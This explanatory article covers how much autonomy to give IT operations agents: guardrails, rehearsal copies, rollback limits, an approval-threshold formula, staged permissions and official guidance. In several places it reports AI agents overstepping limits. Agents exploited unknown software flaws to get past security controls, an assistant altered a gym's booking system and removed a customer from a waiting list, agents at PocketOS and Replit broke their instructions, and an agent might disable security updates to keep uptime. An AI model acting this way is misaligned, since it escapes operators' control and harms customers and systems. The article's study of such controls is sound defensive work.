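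The facts a rule relies on also need a trustworthy source. In AWS's retail example, the customer's status comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, but the order size comes from the agent's own request. Like Microsoft's guard, a rule that depended on current traffic would need to get its figure directly from the monitoring system.

In arguing for Greenlight, Garman said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is nearer 37%). Greenlight helps only with errors that break a rule. An agent that sets 12 replicas when the evening peak needs 20 obeys the shop's rule but still leaves customers waiting. AWS has published no figures on how many harmful actions Greenlight stops, and most of the companies it names as early users say they plan to use it.

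### What a copy leaves out

A rehearsal can miss a fault that only appears under real load. In Huang and colleagues' database tests, one extra second of overload determined whether the system recovered or collapsed, so a copy that handles load slightly better than production could recover from an overload that would make production collapse. Building a copy as large as production would help but would roughly double the bill.

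Outside services are harder to copy, whatever the budget. The shop can't charge real cards in a rehearsal, so its copy uses a fake payment provider that always answers promptly. Suppose the real provider allows the shop 150 connections at once and each replica opens 10. Even the correct change, to 20 replicas, would pass the rehearsal and then fail in production, because the replicas would open 200 connections.

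Cai and colleagues also warn that their method assumes a complete map of which services depend on which. If the warehouse team connected a new program to checkout last week and nobody updated the map, the rehearsal will predict no effect on that program.

A team can make up for some of this by trying the change on a small part of production. For example, it could send 5% of customers to a new version and compare their error rate with everyone else's. The test uses the real load and the real payment provider, though those customers bear the risk. This approach doesn't work for a change that applies everywhere at once, such as a new firewall rule.

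### What a rollback can't bring back

An undo restores settings but can't take back information that people, including attackers, have already seen. If a repair prints a password to a log that many employees can read, going back to the earlier release leaves the password exposed, so engineers have to rotate it. If the agent emails 10,000 customers to say that their orders failed, it can only send another email to apologise.

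Work in progress can also be lost. When Kubernetes cut checkout from ten replicas to two, the eight it shut down lost any half-completed orders they still held only in memory when their grace period ended. Starting new replicas won't recover those orders. Deletion locks wouldn't have prevented the loss, because nobody deleted a database.

Undoing one step can also break a later one. Suppose the agent adds ten replicas in a second data centre, then sends half of the customers there. If it undoes only the first step, those customers are sent to servers that no longer exist. *DART* (2026) argues that saved checkpoints aren't enough to prevent this, because software also has to work out which later steps depend on the one being undone. The paper's method picks a rollback point that leaves finished work valid, and safety tests in five areas found no unsafe rollback among those it approved. Those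 tests covered structured agent tasks, where software can track dependencies. In a live system, a step may have consequences that software can't track, such as a customer having already travelled to collect an order.

### Easier than real incidents

The benchmark faults are mostly simpler than the ones engineers are paged for at night. Dai and colleagues planted each fault in a single service and knew its cause. When they gave the agent a wrong diagnosis in 30% of incidents, its rate of wrong repairs rose from 11.2% to 15.1%. The best result in the SREGym tests by Clark and colleagues was an error rate close to 30%, so in practice the agent may get wrong diagnoses more often than that.

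The tests also measure recovery over too short a period. Dai and colleagues count an incident as resolved if the measurements recover within 60 seconds, while Cai and colleagues require three healthy readings ten seconds apart. One fault used in GuardedAct's tests is a memory leak, which a restart would hide long enough to pass that check.

A company can build a harder test by replaying last year's incidents, giving the agent only the telemetry that was available at the time. The test should include false alarms and faults that cleared up by themselves, because an agent that has only seen faults needing intervention gets no practice at leaving systems alone.

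## Deciding when an agent may act without asking

Waiting for approval costs a company money if the agent was right, and acting without approval costs money if it was wrong. Suppose the online shop loses $1,000 a minute while checkout is down, and the on-call engineer needs ten minutes to wake up and approve a repair. Let B be the loss the shop avoids by not waiting, here $10,000. Let H be the harm if the agent's action is wrong, and p the chance that it is right. On average, acting unattended gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, so it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Rearranged, the condition is:

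p > H / (H + B)

The table applies this to three actions. All the dollar figures are invented.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Chance of being right must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a spare replica | $2,000 | 17% |
| Withdraw a credential | $500,000 | 98% |
| Delete data | $5 million | 99.8% |

An agent that is right only one time in five should still restart the replica, because five attempts would save $10,000 and cost $8,000. It should ask before a deletion even if it is right 99 times out of 100, because the 99 correct deletions would save $990,000 and the wrong one would lose $5 million.

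The threshold also depends on how quickly a person can answer. During the day, an engineer at a desk might approve the restart within a minute, so B falls to $1,000 and the threshold rises from 17% to 67%. A team could reasonably let its agent restart replicas without asking at night but require approval during office hours.

The formula assumes that the approver would stop every wrong action. If approvers catch only a share c of them, waiting prevents only cH of harm, so cH replaces H in the formula. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the threshold for withdrawing a credential falls from 98% to 87%. The lower threshold doesn't make the agent safer, so the better response is to improve the reviews.

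### What the formula leaves out

A team rarely knows p well. This hardly matters for the replica, because any value from 20% to 100% leads to the same decision, but it matters a lot for the credential. An agent that is right 99% of the time gains the shop an average of $4,900 per withdrawal, while one that is right 97% of the time loses it an average of $5,300. The best agent in the SREGym tests named the correct cause 72.6% of the time, which is far above the threshold for the restart and far below the other two thresholds.

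An agent's stated confidence can't replace a measurement of how often it is right. *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* (Meesala, 2026) describes building an operations agent that was "confidently wrong" when tested on a simulated system with planted faults.

H is even harder to estimate, because rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose one wrong restart in 1,000 sets off a metastable failure that costs $5 million. The average harm of a wrong restart then rises from $2,000 to about $7,000, and the threshold from 17% to 41%. A record of a few hundred restarts would probably not include one such failure. The formula also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $5,000, but losing $5 million could bankrupt a small company.

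Finally, agents can all make the same mistake. Suppose a company runs an agent on each of 100 services, and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading a new log format and making a wrong repair. If the mistakes are independent, there will be one wrong repair on average. If the agents share a model and always err together, there is a 99% chance of no wrong repairs and a 1% chance of 100 at once. The average is the same, but the on-call team could handle one wrong repair and would be overwhelmed by 100.

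### Agents as first responders

Boris Tane argues that agents can already do most on-call work and should be the first to respond to alerts, and he has started a company based on this idea. Each agent would have a tool for paging a person, and developers would step in "only when an agent genuinely cannot figure something out" (quoted in Hochstein, 2026, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*). Tane doesn't expect most teams to do this.

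The formula supports Tane's plan for frequent faults whose repairs cause little disruption, especially at night. The plan also depends on the agent recognising when it can't fix a fault, and the evidence that agents can do this is poor. In the SREGym tests, the agents that blamed working code for a failing disk did so every time and never suggested checking the disk. A team can rely less on the agent's judgement by setting a timer outside the agent that pages an engineer if the alert hasn't cleared after five minutes or two attempted repairs.

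Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, agrees that agents will fix many incidents but expects some very strange failures. He compares an operations agent to an automatic control system. According to Ashby's law, a principle from control theory, a controller that has to handle more states of a system must be more complex. An agent's complexity therefore lets it deal with many kinds of fault, but also makes its behaviour hard to predict. Hochstein argues that unexpected behaviour by complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

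Hochstein's more recent example is a talk by OpenAI about agents whose behaviour led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls so they could finish their work, which a human colleague would be very unlikely to do. Hochstein expects more capable models to be harder to reason about.

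In the incident he fears, the agents meet a fault they can't handle and try to repair it anyway, and each attempt makes things worse. By the time a person joins, the original fault is mixed up with the effects of the attempted repairs, and the agents may still be making changes while engineers try to undo them.

This is a prediction, and Hochstein gives no case of it happening with an operations agent. But simpler automation has already caused a similar problem. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to switch off a system that kept removing healthy capacity from load balancers. A company can prepare by giving its engineers one switch that stops all changes by agents and a chronological list of every change agents have made.

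Tane and Hochstein both expect agents to fix routine faults. In harder incidents, Tane expects the agent to page someone, but Hochstein worries that it will keep trying to fix the problem itself. The value of Tane's plan depends on how often that happens. Suppose agents save a company $5,000 on each of 200 routine incidents a year, or $5 million over five years, and cause one disaster in that time. The company still comes out ahead if the disaster costs $3 million, but it would have been better off without agents if the disaster costs $10 million.

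Microsoft takes a position between these two. It restricts its agent, but argues that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". It wants to make many more actions safe for the agent to take alone by putting controls outside the agent's reach. Such controls lower H in the formula, whereas a better model raises p. If the shop could reinstate a withdrawn credential within minutes, the harm of a wrong withdrawal might fall from $500,000 to $20,000, and the threshold from 98% to 67%.

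Microsoft sells such an agent, so it has an interest in customers letting the agent do more. Yet in its own production environment, Microsoft still required approval for every write, a rule it considers safe but too blunt.

Meesala thinks people should always approve production changes and calls human approval "part of the architecture" rather than a temporary limitation. The agent he proposes finds the cause, drafts a small correction, then stops.

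An IT operations agent can provide much of its benefit without permission to change anything. Suppose that in a typical night-time outage, the engineer needs 10 minutes to wake up and log in, 30 to find the cause and 5 to repair it. An agent that finds the cause while the engineer is getting up saves up to 30 minutes. Letting it make the repair as well saves roughly another 10. That extra saving is still worthwhile when the repair is as minor as restarting a replica, so always requiring approval for every change seems too strict.

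### The benefits Microsoft reports

When Microsoft released Azure SRE Agent for general use in March 2026, it claimed to be running more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services. It said they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents and were saving over 20,000 engineering hours a month. That is about 15 hours a month per agent, or the work of about 125 full-time engineers at 160 hours a month each.

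These are large savings if the figures are right, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it measured them. The announcement gives no period for the 35,000 incidents, which come to about 27 per agent. Microsoft also doesn't define "mitigated", or say how many repairs people approved and how many made an incident worse. Without that last number, customers can't estimate p or H from Microsoft's experience.

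Microsoft also reports that Ecolab, an early customer, cut its daily performance alerts from between 30 and 40 to fewer than 10. The drop may reflect fewer faults. It could also come from grouping alerts or raising the thresholds that trigger them, which would help Ecolab's engineers but not necessarily its customers.

Academic benchmarks measure how well agents handle planted faults, not how many hours they save at a company. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 publications and other records, with searches up to August 2026. They call the weaker evidence for agents that make changes a "capability-assurance gap". They also separated evidence about AI agents from evidence about the tools around them. For example, even if a program that checks network changes has worked well for years, that doesn't show that an AI agent can use it successfully.

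On this evidence, a company has better grounds for expecting help with diagnosis than for expecting fewer or shorter outages from unattended repairs.

### Low-risk and high-risk actions

Most teams can sort actions by how much damage a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it, even if they can't put a dollar figure on every action. Many risky actions have a safer alternative that an agent can take without asking.

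| An agent can reasonably do this alone | A person should approve this | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Drain one faulty replica while the others have spare capacity | Restart a database | The database may lose its quorum |
| Add replicas, up to a fixed limit | Remove replicas | Too many cost money, but too few stop the service |
| Make an extra backup | Delete backups or keep them for less time | The shop may need the lost copy later |
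| Block one client for 15 minutes | Withdraw a shared credential | Every program that uses the credential may fail |
| Group related alerts in one message | Silence a production alert | Nobody gets paged about the next fault |
| Draft a change to a role or firewall rule | Apply it | The change may open the system to an attacker |

Meesala's similar list of things an agent shouldn't do directly includes rotating secrets, changing access policies, deleting infrastructure, suppressing alerts, merging code and starting deployments.

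Teams need to classify each action an agent takes, because a harmless task can lead to a harmful action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which runs Australia's cyber security centre, commented on a news report about a personal AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

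Small actions can also add up. Removing one of ten replicas at a quiet hour is harmless, but an agent that does it nine times leaves only one running. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined effect of the agent's actions, for example as a minimum number of replicas.

The limits also have to suit the service. Meesala's example check blocks any database connection pool smaller than 5 or larger than 100. It would have accepted the shop's faulty release, which set the pool to 5. To catch that error, the shop would need a minimum based on checkout's own traffic. At 30 requests a second, checkout needs at least 6 connections, even if requests arrive evenly.

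### Permission in stages

A team can let an agent earn each permission separately. Bilal and colleagues describe autonomy as a ladder on which each rung has three parts:

rung = (tools for reading, tools for writing, gates the agent can't bypass)

Permission to propose a change is also separate from permission to carry it out. To restart a checkout replica, for example, a shop might let the agent read telemetry and evict one pod, but only after software confirms that there is enough spare capacity.

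The table shows how the shop could get to that point. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Posts a diagnosis and a proposed repair | 45 of 50 diagnoses match the confirmed cause | Not applicable |
| Shadow comparison | Records its decision, which the engineer can't see | 45 of 50 decisions are right and none would have caused an outage | Fewer than 40 of the last 50 are right |
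| Low-risk actions | Restarts one replica of checkout alone | 300 shadow decisions about rollbacks without a serious error | 4 wrong restarts in the last 100, or any restart outside the limits |
| Wider scope | Also rolls back checkout's releases alone | Each further action needs its own shadow test | One rollback that causes an outage |

In the shadow stage, the agent and the engineer work on the same incident separately. The engineer doesn't see the agent's decision, which prevents automation bias from leading them to accept a wrong one. The team should compare both decisions with the cause it eventually confirms, rather than count how often they match, because the agent and the engineer can both be wrong.

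A shadow test can't show what would have happened after a repair that nobody made. If the agent proposed rolling back a release and the engineer restarted a replica instead, the team has to judge whether the rollback would have worked. The team can check some of these cases in a copy of the system.

The 300 decisions come from the same 3 ÷ n rule that limits what Malik's record of zero critical incidents can prove. The rule works because an agent that makes a serious error in 1% of decisions has less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent ones without an error:

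0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the agent makes one error, the team needs about 470 decisions to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

The more harm an action can do, the more trials an agent needs before it may act without asking. With B at $10,000, withdrawing a credential requires an error rate below about 2%, which takes about 150 error-free trials to show. Deleting data requires a rate below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500. A company that deletes two databases a month would need more than 60 years to complete that many trials, so it should leave deletion to people.

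Even 300 trials would take two and a half years if checkout has ten suitable faults a month, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. Replaying old incidents is faster and lets the team repeat the test after each change of model. But the trials have to resemble the incidents the agent will face, so 300 replays of the same stuck replica are weak evidence about other faults. An overall average can also hide the faults where an agent needs supervision. If one fault in ten is new, an agent that is right about 99% of familiar faults and 60% of new ones will still be right 95% of the time.

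The team also has to allow for bad luck when deciding whether to withdraw permission. An agent with a true error rate of 1% makes at least one mistake in about 63% of runs of 100 actions, so withdrawing permission after any mistake would remove most agents that meet the standard. Such an agent makes four or more mistakes in only about 2% of runs, so that many mistakes is good evidence that something has changed. A single mistake is enough if it causes an outage or bypasses a control, because the harm is too serious to wait for three more.

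Software outside the agent should demote it automatically, as in the cloud network that Malik describes. Otherwise, the agent keeps its permissions until someone reviews the figures, and no one is likely to have time for that during a large outage.

### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is the most detailed official advice. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In one of its examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

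Taken literally, this would rule out much of what operations agents do, since production logs are often sensitive and checkout is critical to the shop. But for riskier actions, the same document calls for human approval where mistakes could do serious harm, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records", and says requests to delete logs should be held until a person has reviewed them. The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, without input from the agent. A team could argue that restarting one of ten replicas isn't a "system reset", though a cautious reader might disagree.

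The six agencies also recommend increasing autonomy gradually and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it or roll it back. They don't give an error rate or a number of trials, so each company has to choose its own conditions.

The guidance suggests "multi agent approval for moderate stakes actions", with a person as well when the stakes are high. Extra agents help only to the extent that they miss different dangerous actions. If three reviewing agents each miss 5% of dangerous actions independently, all three miss only 1 in 8,000. If they run on the same model and miss the same ones, 1 in 20 still gets through.

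In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) put more weight on expansion, advising organisations to begin with "clearly defined, lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", while keeping human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. This advice fits an operations agent more easily than the low-risk rule from May.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly tells organisations to "start small" and "plan for failure", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. After several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published further advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled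 access. DIGIT reports that organisations should also identify "red lines" the agent must not cross and state when it should stop and ask a person. Controls outside the agent need to enforce such written instructions, because agents at PocketOS and Replit broke the instructions they were given.

OWASP, known for its lists of software security risks, treats too much autonomy as a vulnerability. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to "require a human to approve high-impact actions before they are taken". The risk ranked sixth on the 2025 list for applications built on language models and, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, third on the 2026 list. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for the new edition, but the ranking doesn't show how often each risk causes harm.

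OWASP's separate list for agents goes beyond least privilege by adding a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". An agent might need access to restart checkout but still have to ask each time. This is stricter than the threshold formula, because the shop would have to show that the agent needs to act alone, not just that doing so would save money.

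The announcement of that list by OWASP (2025) also warns that "confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions".
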